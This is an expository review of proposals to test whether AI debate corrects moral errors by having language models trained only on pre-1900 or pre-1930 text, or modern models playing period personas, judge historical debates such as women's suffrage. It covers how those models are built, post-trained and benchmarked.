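# Simulating historical judges with language models trained on period-restricted text

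## What the test asks and how debate before a judge works

A moral retrodiction test is an experiment to find out whether people of an earlier time, judging a debate, would have favoured a moral reform that came later. Retrodiction means using the evidence a period left behind to infer something about it that nobody recorded. For example, no woman in Britain could vote for a member of Parliament in 1900. Parliament extended that vote to many women over thirty in 1918, and to women on the same terms as men in 1928. The test would try to determine whether a group of British readers in 1900 would have come to favour women's suffrage if they had read the best arguments for and against it, with each side free to answer the other.

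Britain's 1918 suffrage law is poor evidence of what argument alone could have achieved in 1900, because a militant suffrage campaign and a world war came in between. Nobody can ask the readers of 1900 either. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) describe the general problem that archives don't contain answers to questions nobody asked at the time, and that later events change how people remember a period they lived through. They put such questions to a language model trained on old text instead. They use the model to study how people today see the past, whereas a moral retrodiction test would use it as the judge.

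Nobody seems to have published a run of the whole test, but researchers have separately studied its parts, which are models that write from an earlier date (or as if from one) and debates in which AI systems argue before a judge.

### Why AI safety researchers care

Developers train current AI systems partly on people's judgments of which answers are better. This works as long as people can tell, but it becomes less reliable on questions that supervisors cannot check. Moral questions add a further difficulty, because a whole society can be confident and wrong with nobody outside it to point out the mistake.

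Researchers can use past moral errors to test whether debate corrects moral mistakes. Most people now think they know the right answer on slavery or votes for women, and a great many people at the time held the wrong one. If open debate can correct such mistakes at all, it should have persuaded at least some of those earlier judges. Moving readers of 1900 towards suffrage through debate would be some reason, though far from a conclusive one, to expect debate to move present-day judges away from errors they cannot yet see. If debate didn't change those readers' views, or hardened them against reform, that would be a warning about relying on it for today's moral questions. Both inferences assume that present values are correct, which is open to dispute.

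Using history this way has a precedent in alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people want. *ProgressGym* (2024) is a framework of texts from 1221 to 2022 and 18 language models spread over those centuries, designed to let AI systems learn how moral beliefs change. It responds to the worry that AI systems consulted by millions of people could freeze moral opinions as they stood when the systems were trained. A moral retrodiction test is narrower because it examines only whether one procedure, argument before a judge, would have moved opinion in the right direction.

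### The debate proposal of 2018

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to supervise systems that know more than the people overseeing them. In its simplest form it is a game for two AI debaters and a weaker judge:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
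4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, going by which debater offered more that was true and useful.

One debater's win is the other's loss. Developers would train the debaters by self-play, the method used to train the strongest Go programs. In self-play, a system repeatedly plays against a copy of itself, and training reinforces whatever wins.

The standard example is a debate about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first debater objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to see why each point matters once a debater has raised it, without having to think of the passport problem or its solution.

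Debate depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the claim holds, honesty is the winning strategy and training pushes both debaters towards it. Irving and colleagues leave this to be tested by experiment, but they see reason for hope because an honest debater can choose where to attack. For example, a judge with pencil and paper cannot count the prime numbers below one million. But suppose a debater must state both the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and the opponent names that half. The debater must then split the count for that half in the same way. After about twenty halvings, the debaters disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

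This idea has a formal version in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how much computation they need. Let H be a judge who can run only quick procedures, and let q be the question.

- If the judge answers alone, the result is H(q), and the judge can settle only questions that are easy to compute (the class called P).
- If one system offers a supporting argument x for the judge to check, the question becomes whether there is an x such that H(q, x) comes out true. This covers problems whose solutions are easy to verify, the class NP.
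- If an opponent may reply with y, the question is whether there is an x such that H(q, x, y) comes out true for every y. An argument now counts only if it survives every possible reply.

Each further turn of debate adds another layer of argument. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debaters can lead a judge with limited computing time to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. A short debate is enough because it follows a single line through the tree of possible arguments, and if both debaters are strong, the outcome of that line is evidence about the rest of the tree.

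The proof assumes a judge who can check only small steps but always checks them correctly. It leaves out the errors that settled opinions, such as those about women and politics, can cause, and these errors matter most for the readers of 1900.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images. They trained a classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time. Two programs that could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had to name in advance. The classifier favoured the true digit on 88.9% of images. With four pixels, accuracy was 48.2% for random pixels and the honest program won 85.2% of debates. When the other program did not have to commit to one false digit, the honest program's success rate with six pixels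 fell to 74.4%. The researchers assigned the sides in this experiment, whereas in the full proposal neither debater has to lie and they may both end up defending the same answer. Recognising digits is very different from judging a debate about suffrage, but a moral retrodiction test would also have to assign sides, with one debater for the reform and one against it throughout, or there might be no debate to judge.

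*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) both report that debates in ordinary language have since produced mixed results.

### Why moral questions are harder

To find out whether debate works, an experimenter needs to know the right answer independently of the debate. This is feasible for factual questions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, could score their judges because specialists had already checked the claims about COVID-19 against scientific articles. There is no such answer key for whether a law is just. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, point out that debate is meant for problems that have no other source of truth, where nobody can measure whether it succeeded.

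A debate also needs to end at something the judge can check. The argument about primes ends at a single number, and the argument about digits ends at a single pixel. Parts of the suffrage question also end in checkable facts, such as how women voted in places that already let them. Other parts don't obviously do so. Two debaters might agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a wife has a claim to a political voice separate from her husband's.

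The judge's prior, the answer he or she would give before reading the debate, can also affect the verdict. People tend to rate an argument more by whether they already accept its conclusion than by whether the conclusion follows, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. Irving and colleagues recognized that this could make their proposal fail on moral questions, and asked, "will humans be convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments?" They left the matter to future experiments. One check they suggested is to record the judge's opinion after successive statements. If it is still shifting back and forth at the end, the debate has not worked.

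Irving and Askell suspect that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. A biased judge who is willing to adjust once someone exposes the bias would reach better verdicts with debate than without it, but a judge who welcomes whatever confirms the bias would reach worse ones, because the winning debater would learn to supply it. Debate would therefore help judges above some threshold of ability and harm the verdicts of those below it. Irving and Askell offer this threshold as an intuition and allow that it might differ from question to question or be a wide grey zone. On the question of suffrage, the readers of 1900 could have been on either side of it.

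Researchers can test moral judgment without a full answer key by using a partial one. Irving and Askell give the example of a study by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent around 5,000 résumés to employers, varied only whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American, and found that the name changed the chance of a reply. An experimenter could put the same decision to a judge after a short debate and see whether the effect shrinks. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but the result can still be scored because most people agree that the name should have made no difference.

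A past moral reform provides a partial answer key of the same sort. It also meets two conditions that Irving and Askell set for any useful test, that the wrong answer should look plausible and that the judge should not already know the right one. A present-day juror has believed in women's suffrage since childhood, so neither condition holds, and a debate before that juror would reveal almost nothing. The test therefore needs a judge from the period, and since none are left, that judge has to be simulated.

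### How a language model could play the judge

A language model is a program that predicts which text is likely to come next. According to Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s*, it builds its reply one word at a time by calculating the most likely next word, though the unit is really a token, which may be a word or a piece of one. In training, the program predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, it adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, to make the tokens that really came next slightly more probable. Facts and opinions are implicit in the model's predictions and are not stored in a separate list. Its position on women's suffrage, for example, is implicit in the probabilities it gives to different ways of continuing a sentence on the subject. An experimenter can read those probabilities directly or let the model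 write.

A model with only this training is called a base model. Given the text "Ought women to have the vote?", it might produce an answer, three more questions, or the rest of a newspaper column, because any of these could follow that sentence in print. Post-training then turns the base model into one that answers questions and follows instructions, usually by training it on many example exchanges. The prompt is the text a user gives the model to respond to. In a moral retrodiction test, it would contain the question, the whole debate, and a request for a verdict.

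Every model also has a cut-off date, after which no text is meant to enter its training. For an ordinary model, this is when the developers stopped collecting text. A period-trained model has a cut-off set much earlier, such as a century ago. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, call this a "vintage" model, a phrase they take from the AI researcher Owain Evans. Their own model was trained on English text from before 1931, which very likely covers the suffrage laws of 1918 and 1928, so it would be a compromised judge of whether to pass them. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, use text from before the First World War, but this could still include accounts of the militant suffrage campaign. A model meant to simulate a reader of 1900 needs a cut-off of about 1900. Post-training is a further difficulty because the example exchanges usually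 come from people alive now or from present-day models. Luo and colleagues had to construct theirs from old documents.

The other way to build the judge is to have a present-day model play the part, using a period persona. The experimenter can write a prompt ("You are a schoolmaster in Leeds in 1900") or fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on passages from the period. Either is far cheaper than training a model from scratch. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) fine-tuned a commercial model on about 200 old passages for $29.50. They put the cost of training even a small and rather incoherent model from scratch, on books from 1880 to 1914, at $1,440. The drawback of a persona is that the model still has everything it learned before. Hackaday's *living in the llm past* (2026) describes telling ChatGPT that it was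 a person living in Glasgow in 1200, but its answers still hinted at North America and the atom.

There are roughly three views on such judges. The first is that the judge must be a period-trained model, because a model that has read about the reform and absorbed the values that came with it cannot show how people without that knowledge or those values would have decided. The second is that a present-day model in a period role judges better, because the much smaller period-trained models lack the abilities needed to weigh a long argument. The third, sceptical view is that neither kind of model represents past people. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) raise this doubt in *Chronologic*, where they note that a model of surviving texts may not be a model of the minds that wrote them.

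The disagreement is partly about whether later knowledge and values reach the judge despite the precautions. It is also about whether a simulated judge responds to argument as a person would, or changes its verdict for reasons that have little to do with the case it has read. Even those who trust the judge can disagree about what a verdict for reform would show.

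## The case for judges trained only on the text of their period

A present-day model that plays a reader of 1900 has to behave as if it had not been trained on anything written since. Supporters of period-trained models think it cannot do this reliably, because a prompt does not change the parameters that store what it has learned. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth write in *History LLMs* that commercial models "cannot forget" and that no prompt will fully remove their hindsight. They compare such a model to a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938, who cannot un-know the war and the Holocaust.

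A model trained only on period text has no later knowledge to suppress. In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a model on texts from 1800 to 1875. They write that it isn't pretending to be unaware of the aeroplane, because "it cannot know". They add that "know" is a metaphor here. The model holds statistical patterns from nineteenth-century writing, and that writing contained no pattern for powered flight.

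The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives an example from talkie, the model with a cut-off at the end of 1930. Asked whether a second world war was coming, talkie answered no, on the ground that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", and then hedged with warnings about China and Japan and about Italy and Yugoslavia. A present-day model could produce the same reply, but only by imitating a mistake. (Talkie's ignorance isn't perfect either, since some facts about that war slipped into its training text.)

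Hindsight could affect a verdict on women's suffrage. A present-day model in the role of a Leeds schoolmaster has been trained on text saying that women got the vote and that most people later thought the opponents were wrong. Even if it left this out of its answer, it could rate the case for reform more highly than the schoolmaster would have. Yakura and colleagues cite earlier work in which telling a model to use an earlier cut-off did not reliably remove later knowledge, especially where that knowledge was only causally related to the question. Suppose a debater claims that wives will simply vote as their husbands do. A model trained on text about the elections after 1918 may rate this claim differently from one that was not, even though the claim doesn't mention 1918.

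The other half of the argument concerns values. Developers train commercial models not to produce bigoted text, and Grigorian and Yaghoobian object that a model which refuses to write racist or imperialist prose is useless for studying racism or empire. They did not remove the prejudices from their own texts, in which masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones by about five to one. In the trained model, the word "progress" lies close to "dominion" and "conquest", whereas in a modern model it lies close to "improvement" and "invention".

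A moral retrodiction test needs a judge with the prejudices of its period, because the debate has to work against them. Even period-trained models could lose these prejudices. Luo and colleagues, who made the 1913 model TypewriterLM, plan to add guardrails against harmful output to future releases. If the guardrails soften what the model writes about women, those releases will be worse judges for this test than the current one.

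Underwood and colleagues came to a similar position in 2025 from evidence about style. Showing a present-day model samples of period prose did not make it write like the period. Fine-tuning produced imitations that fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still tell them from real period prose. The researchers tentatively concluded that a model may have to learn from period prose from the start. This evidence may not carry over to judgment, since a model might write unconvincing Edwardian prose and still weigh an argument much as an Edwardian would, or the reverse.

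### The dead as experimental subjects

The idea of running experiments on such models comes from psychology. In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) proposed that models trained on historical texts could simulate populations of participants from past societies. Psychologists could then question these simulated participants directly, instead of having to infer what people valued from indirect evidence such as marriage records and the wording of books. As quoted in Popular Science, Varnum and colleagues imagine comparing how readily Vikings, ancient Romans and early modern Japanese cooperate in economic games, or exploring typical attitudes to gender roles in ancient Persia or medieval Europe.

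In the Scientific American interview *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*, Varnum gave two reasons for thinking that models trained on a period's text could simulate its people. Researchers had repeated 70 large survey experiments with participants simulated by ChatGPT, and the results correlated at about 0.9 with those from real people. Other researchers had found that current models resemble people in Western and English-speaking countries more than people elsewhere, as one would expect from their training text. Varnum reasoned that if text shapes the simulated psychology this much, different text should produce a different psychology.

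The survey result is relevant to debate because a survey experiment measures how people's answers change when researchers vary what they read beforehand, and a debate judge's answers also have to change with what it reads. But the 0.9 comes from a model far more capable than any period-trained one, simulating people of its own time, and its training text may have included reports of similar experiments. Varnum said that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet run a modern experiment on a historical model. He expected the first attempts to go back only 100 or 150 years, which would include the suffrage debate. He also called it a "really vexing challenge" that surviving texts come mostly from educated elites.

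Göttlich, Loibner, Voth and Guohui Jiang have been building models of this kind at the universities of Zurich and Cologne. They call the family Ranke-4B, after Leopold von Ranke, the historian who wanted to show the past as it actually was. According to iamwil's *History-LLMs Project*, a summary of the team's project page, each model has 4 billion parameters and the team trains it from scratch on 80 billion tokens, drawn from a dated collection of 600 billion. The cut-offs are 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. This range would be useful for a moral retrodiction test, because an experimenter could put the same debate to the 1913 and 1929 models and see how much sixteen more years of text changed the verdict, while keeping the judge's size and design the same.

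Göttlich and colleagues write that models trained only on a period's text reproduce its beliefs, uncertainties and moral judgments more reliably than prompted models do. They give no measurements in their article and refer readers to their public code repository for detailed results. History-llms, the team's account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, still listed no public collections in May 2026. Talkie and TypewriterLM are easier to examine because their makers have published both the models and descriptions of how they built them.

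### Collecting and cleaning the text

Building a period-trained model starts with finding enough text that is certainly old. Luo and colleagues collected about 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of it comes from digitised books in Harvard's libraries. The rest includes British Library books, parliamentary debates, Royal Society papers and Old Bailey trials. The parliamentary debates are probably the closest thing in the collection to a moral retrodiction test, but they make up only about 0.3% of it.

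Levine and colleagues used a wider range of sources for talkie, gathering 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They stopped at the end of 1930 because works published up to then are now out of copyright in the United States. They used only English text because checking the sources takes close familiarity with the language.

A catalogue date is not enough to exclude later text, because a book dated 1925 may carry a preface from a 1960 edition, and libraries add stamps and catalogue numbers. Researchers have tried several ways to keep newer material out, though none can guarantee a clean result. Luo and colleagues wrote rules to strip out ownership stamps, donors' notes, web addresses and publishers' details. Levine and colleagues filtered documents with a classifier that looks for short runs of words that don't belong before 1931.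 For a Classical Chinese model, *Lüshi-1840* (2026) used a present-day language model to sort books by date.

Another problem is that all of talkie's text began on paper, and a program has to turn photographs of the pages into letters, a process called optical character recognition (OCR). Conventional OCR works poorly unless the page is clean and its layout is simple. In a page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* that Levine and colleagues reproduce, "surely" has become "4ureLy" and "City" has become "Cit4".

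To measure the effect of such errors, Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same pre-1931 texts. For a given amount of computing, a model trained on conventional OCR output reached only 30% of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions. Cleaning the output with simple search-and-replace rules raised this to about 70%. Modern AI transcribers read old pages far more accurately, but Levine and colleagues found that these systems tend to insert modern facts, which defeats the purpose of training only on period text. The team is developing its own OCR system and plans to retranscribe the whole collection.

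Luo and colleagues dealt with bad scans mostly by discarding them. They kept Harvard books only if the scan scored above 92 for quality, dropped paragraphs of fewer than 100 characters, and rejoined words split across lines. This made the text cleaner but reduced an already small supply.

### Tokenizer and training

A model reads text as tokens, so the next step is to choose them. Luo and colleagues used byte-pair encoding, which starts from the smallest units of text and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair until it reaches a chosen vocabulary size, here 32,000 tokens. They ran it on their own collection because a ready-made tokenizer has a vocabulary drawn from modern text. Grigorian and Yaghoobian did the same, citing "connexion", an old spelling that modern tokenizers break into three pieces. Their tokenizer split Victorian words into 8 to 10% fewer fragments than modern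 tokenizers did. This is a small gain in efficiency, and it also removes one minor way that modern language could influence the model.

The training is ordinary. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and follows the design of Meta's Llama 3 models. It trained on about 140 billion tokens, roughly two and a half passes through its 54-billion-token dataset. Talkie has 13 billion parameters.

Amateurs can train small models of this kind. Grigorian and Yaghoobian trained their 1.2-billion-parameter model in under five days on rented hardware. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes a 340-million-parameter model with a cut-off of 1900 that cost about $80.

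The amount of text these models are designed to take in at once limits what they could judge. TypewriterLM can take in 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, which is enough for a moderate debate and the instructions. Grigorian and Yaghoobian's model takes 2,048 tokens. So does the smaller version of GPT-1900, a model of pre-1900 English, according to its model card, *GPT-1900 (D26, 22B tokens)*. That leaves perhaps 1,500 words for both sides and the question together.

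A cut-off also sets only the latest date of the text, and most of the text is older. Most of TypewriterLM's collection dates from 1800 to 1900, so the model of "1913" was trained mainly on nineteenth-century writing. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* quotes David Duvenaud, one of talkie's makers, as saying that models like talkie can't yet work out their own cut-off date. An experimenter who wants a verdict from 1900 therefore has to put the date in the prompt, which brings back a little of the role-playing that this kind of model was meant to avoid.

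### Teaching the model to answer

A base model trained this way still needs post-training, and the usual example exchanges would teach it present-day facts, manners and opinions. The talkie and TypewriterLM teams both recognized this risk and handled it differently.

Levine and colleagues began with old books that have something like a question-and-answer form, such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They turned these into pairs of instructions and responses and fine-tuned talkie on them. Talkie still didn't follow instructions well enough, so they had it respond to a range of made-up requests, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the responses, and trained talkie towards the kind Claude preferred. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they generated conversations between talkie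 and another Claude model, Opus 4.6, and fine-tuned talkie on a selection of them to fix remaining problems.

Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule for TypewriterLM. Each training answer must come from a passage in a source written before 1913. A program checks that every word of the answer appears either in the passage or on a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this", and that any number in the answer also appears in the passage. The program allows for changes of word ending and for scanning errors, but little else. For example, if a passage about the franchise contains the words "property" and "wives" but not "equality", the program would reject an answer that used "equality", however well the word fitted.

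They made two sets of examples under this rule. The small set has 1,030 examples, including fifteen dialogues from sources such as catechisms, Lucian and Dickens, and another fifteen from parliamentary debates of 1853 to 1864 that use the original speeches word for word as replies. For the large set, they kept passages of old text as the answers and trained TypewriterLM itself to write the questions, which produced 287,860 pairs after filtering.

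The rule keeps modern vocabulary out of the answers, but modern judgment still affected the choice of questions and answers. A Claude model wrote the questions for the small set, which people then reviewed, and a present-day model decided which examples in both sets were good enough to keep. This influence is probably much weaker than in talkie's case, where Claude's preferences directly shaped what talkie wrote. It could still matter on a subject like women's suffrage if the filter favored the more reasonable-sounding passages.

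The strictness seems to have reduced ability only slightly. GPT-1900 learned to answer from text that modern models wrote freely. GPT-4o-mini, a present-day model, compared GPT-1900's answers with TypewriterLM's on 376 requests that a model of the past could be expected to handle. It preferred the TypewriterLM trained on the small set 46.5% of the time and the one trained on the large set 42.0% of the time. On a separate test of following precise instructions, the large-set version did about as well as talkie on three of four measures, while the small-set version did clearly worse on all four.

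Levine and colleagues accept that Claude's feedback has made talkie less true to its period, and they hope eventually to use their own period base models as the judges in post-training. In this kind of training, the model learns to write in the way the judge rewards. A judge trained on web text rewards what web users expect of a chat assistant, and an earlier 7-billion-parameter talkie wrote in listicles after this training. Using a judge trained only on text from before 1931 would avoid passing on those expectations, and post-training could then run entirely without modern models.

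Grading answers in post-training is close to the judge's job in a moral retrodiction test, since both involve reading competing texts and picking the better one. Levine and colleagues expect to hand the grading over to period models only as they build larger ones. This suggests they don't yet think a 13-billion-parameter model can grade chat replies well enough, and a debate about suffrage is harder to grade. An experimenter could avoid post-training by using the base model with likelihood scoring, which infers the model's choice from the probabilities it assigns to fixed answers. This removes Claude's influence, but it doesn't help if the base model can't follow the argument.

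### What the models can do

Luo and colleagues ran the same three tests on most of the existing period-trained models. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge are sets of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks which of several endings best continues an everyday scene. All three are multiple choice, so random guessing would get about 25% right. TimeCapsuleLLM is Grigorian and Yaghoobian's model, and Mr. Chatterbox is a small model trained on Victorian British texts. The last two rows are modern models for comparison, both far weaker than the best available now.

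| Model | Parameters | Cut-off | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.22 billion | 1875 | 30.3% | 22.0% | 25.9% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.34 billion | 1899 | 33.9% | 22.9% | 28.2% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 1913 to 1946 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
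| talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 2019 | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

The three models with cut-offs of 1900 or earlier do no better than guessing on the harder science questions. Talkie, the strongest, scores about the same as GPT-2 XL on HellaSwag, although GPT-2 XL is seven years old and has about an eighth as many parameters.

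Part of the gap comes from the tests, because HellaSwag uses present-day English, which is unfamiliar to a model of 1900. Luo and colleagues selected scenes that could belong to any century, such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude rewrite them in the style of about 1800, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and GPT-1900 from 32.3% to 36.0%, while Qwen3-4B fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, barely ahead of talkie at 52.3%. This supports using a period-trained judge, because a debate set in 1900 would be in the English of 1900. The smaller models, however, still score low in either style.

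They also know little history. Luo and colleagues asked each model about events from Wikipedia's timelines, and gave credit only for answers that had the right year and a correct fact not given in the question. On events before each model's cut-off, the tuned talkie scored 34.5%, TypewriterLM at most 6.2%, GPT-1900 5.6% and TimeCapsuleLLM 0%. A real reader in 1900 would not have known every event on Wikipedia's list either, but would have known a good deal about the politics of the time. A judge without that knowledge will depend on the debaters to supply it.

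TimeCapsuleLLM also shows how hard it can be to distinguish period thinking from a model's confusion. When Grigorian and Yaghoobian gave it the word "computer", it described an enlarged and infected lung. They read this as a Victorian chain of association, from computing to the statistics of death and disease and from there to the lungs. They may be right, but a small model that had lost track of the topic would produce similar text, and the same doubt would apply to a simulated judge's verdict.

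Grigorian and Yaghoobian's model, TimeCapsuleLLM, is not the best predictor of Victorian prose. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, and lower is better. On Victorian text it was not trained on, TimeCapsuleLLM scored 37.6, compared with 68.8 for a standard GPT-2 and 16.5 for Mistral-7B, a larger modern model. The comparison is rough because the models split text into different tokens. Grigorian and Yaghoobian reply that a low score isn't the same as historical authenticity, because Mistral-7B was also trained on text written after 1875. That is a fair reply, and it is their whole case. They give up some ability to keep later knowledge out of the model.

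### Talkie and its modern twin

The models compared above differ in size and design as well as in training text, so their scores can't show how much the old text itself reduces ability. To isolate that effect, Levine and colleagues trained a second model with the same design as talkie and the same amount of computing, but on text from the web.

On average, talkie did worse than the twin on standard tests. When the makers removed questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930, the gap shrank by roughly half. The two performed similarly on basic language understanding and work with numbers, and talkie was weaker mainly in knowledge. Levine and colleagues suspect the rest of the gap comes from scanning errors and the different mix of subjects in old text, but they have not separated the two effects.

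These results are fairly encouraging for using talkie as a judge. When both debaters are there to supply facts, understanding the language of the debate matters more to a judge than general knowledge, and training on old text seems to have weakened language understanding the least. However, none of these tests involves following an argument over several pages, so they don't show whether talkie would weigh a long debate as well as its twin.

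A test of programming comes closer to what a judge does, because it requires a model to use something it could not have seen in training. Levine and colleagues showed pairs of period-trained and modern models a few short programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The period-trained models did far worse, as expected, because the web text used to train modern models is full of code. But they did solve some problems, and the number rose slowly with model size. In the best example, talkie saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places and wrote the function that decodes it, which only required changing a plus sign to a minus. All the correct answers were either single lines or small edits like this, so the models can learn something new from the prompt, but only a little. A suffrage debate would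 require more than that, although it would be in English, which the models already know.

The twin could also be useful in a moral retrodiction test. If it and talkie reach different verdicts on the same debate, the difference must come from their training text, not their size or design. Anyone can download both models from talkie-lm, the makers' page on Hugging Face.

### The supply of old text

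Developers usually make a model more capable by giving it more parameters and more text. But the supply of text from before 1900 is fixed, and Luo and colleagues call historical collections "finite and non-renewable". Developers can only find and scan more of what survives, transcribe it better, or train on it more than once, as Luo and colleagues did.

Levine and colleagues are optimistic about the first two. By their preliminary estimate, they can expand their collection to well over a trillion tokens, which they think is enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. They also want to add other languages, which would give the model more to learn from, but a judge that learned much of its politics from French and German newspapers would represent British readers less faithfully.

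An earlier cut-off makes the shortage worse. A collection of a trillion tokens up to 1930 would be considerably smaller if it stopped at 1900, because the most recent decades tend to have the most print. The smaller GPT-1900 was trained on only 22 billion tokens, in two passes.

In April 2026 Levine and colleagues said they were training a larger model, at about the level of GPT-3 (OpenAI's model of 2020), and hoped to release it that summer. They do not seem to have announced its release by early December. In September, Yakura and colleagues still counted the 13-billion-parameter talkie among the largest models of its kind. The most capable period-trained judge available today was therefore trained on text up to 1930, which is too late for the suffrage question. The models with early enough cutoffs for that question answer school science questions at about the level of guessing.

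## The case for present-day models playing judges of the past

The case for period personas starts with the weakness of period-trained models, which read long arguments far less well than present-day models do. A debate judge has to keep two long arguments in mind, notice when a reply misses the objection it is supposed to answer, and separate disputes about fact from disputes about principle. A model that can't do this will still produce a verdict, but the verdict may depend on which side spoke last or whose wording was more familiar.

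Another argument for present-day models is that their training data includes writing from 1900, writing from today, and a great deal of historians' work on the differences between the two. A model trained only on text from before 1900 has no accounts of its period written from outside it. A present-day model might therefore be better at identifying what distinguished a Leeds schoolmaster from a mill owner or a bishop.

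Some evidence suggests that a capable model can extend people's opinions to questions its training text didn't cover. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (Wilkens, 2026) describes an experiment with GPT-3, whose training text ended in October 2019, before the pandemic. The model reproduced partisan differences over COVID-19 policy in 84% of cases. This is encouraging for any simulated judge, including a period-trained one, though GPT-3 is more than ten times the size of talkie.

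### Three ways to give a modern model a period voice

The cheapest way to have a present-day model play a historical judge is to give it a prompt describing the judge and the date. The prompt may also include sample passages for the model to imitate. Fine-tuning takes a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, each paired with a suitable answer. Many researchers save money by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of extra ones.

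In continued training, the experimenter starts with a modern base model and trains it further on raw period text before any post-training. This usually requires much more text than fine-tuning, and it still starts from parameters that modern text has shaped.

Deleting what the model knows about later times would be better still. Wilkens reviews attempts to do this. One team removed most traces of the Harry Potter novels from a 7-billion-parameter model with about an hour of computing on one processor. But researchers who later compared such methods found none that made a model behave as if it had never learned the material. Removing everything written since 1900 would also be a much larger task than removing seven novels.

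### Imitating the prose of 1914

In 2025 Underwood and colleagues tried prompting and fine-tuning on books published between 1905 and 1914. They told GPT-4o, then a leading model, the date of a passage and asked it to continue in the same style, giving it either one example or twenty. They then trained a smaller model to estimate when a text was published, and compared its estimates for GPT-4o's continuations with those for real passages. They measured the gap with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of estimates have the same distribution.

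The gap was 0.310 with one example and slightly worse, at 0.350, with twenty. Most of GPT-4o's continuations looked like twenty-first-century prose. For example, it continued a passage on cold light in photography by discussing "wildlife and candid human photography". GPT-1914, the team's own small period-trained model, had a gap of 0.006.

Fine-tuning did much better. After training on about 2,000 passages, the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.002, as close to real period text as GPT-1914. But a program that estimates dates probably relies on rough signs of style, so the team set a harder test for human readers. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as Alsace, which then belonged to Germany, and beriberi, which doctors then often blamed on a fungus. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on most of these passages and had it answer questions about the rest.

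Three experts first judged whether each answer was plausible for 1914. They accepted 80% of the fine-tuned model's answers, 64% of GPT-4o's and 48% of the untuned GPT-4o-mini's. They found this hard, partly because they had to decide how ethnocentric a writer of 1914 should sound. In a second test, other experts saw four unlabelled answers to each question and tried to pick the one from a real book. They picked the real one 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and the untuned GPT-4o-mini's 4%. Random guessing would have picked each 25% of the time, so the fine-tuned model imitated the real texts fairly well, though far from perfectly.

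Depending on the model, prompting also produced disclaimers in as many as 20% of answers, such as a remark that something was not yet known in 1914. This fault would matter in a judge because someone who makes such remarks is reasoning about 1914 from a later date.

### A wider test of period writing

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since. In September 2026 a larger team, again led by Underwood, tested some of them in *Chronologic*. The team wrote 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, including diaries, letters, trial records, textbooks and novels, and took nearly all the correct answers from those texts. Wilkens explains that this is necessary because nobody alive remembers social life before about 1930, so even experts cannot be the only check on a model of it.

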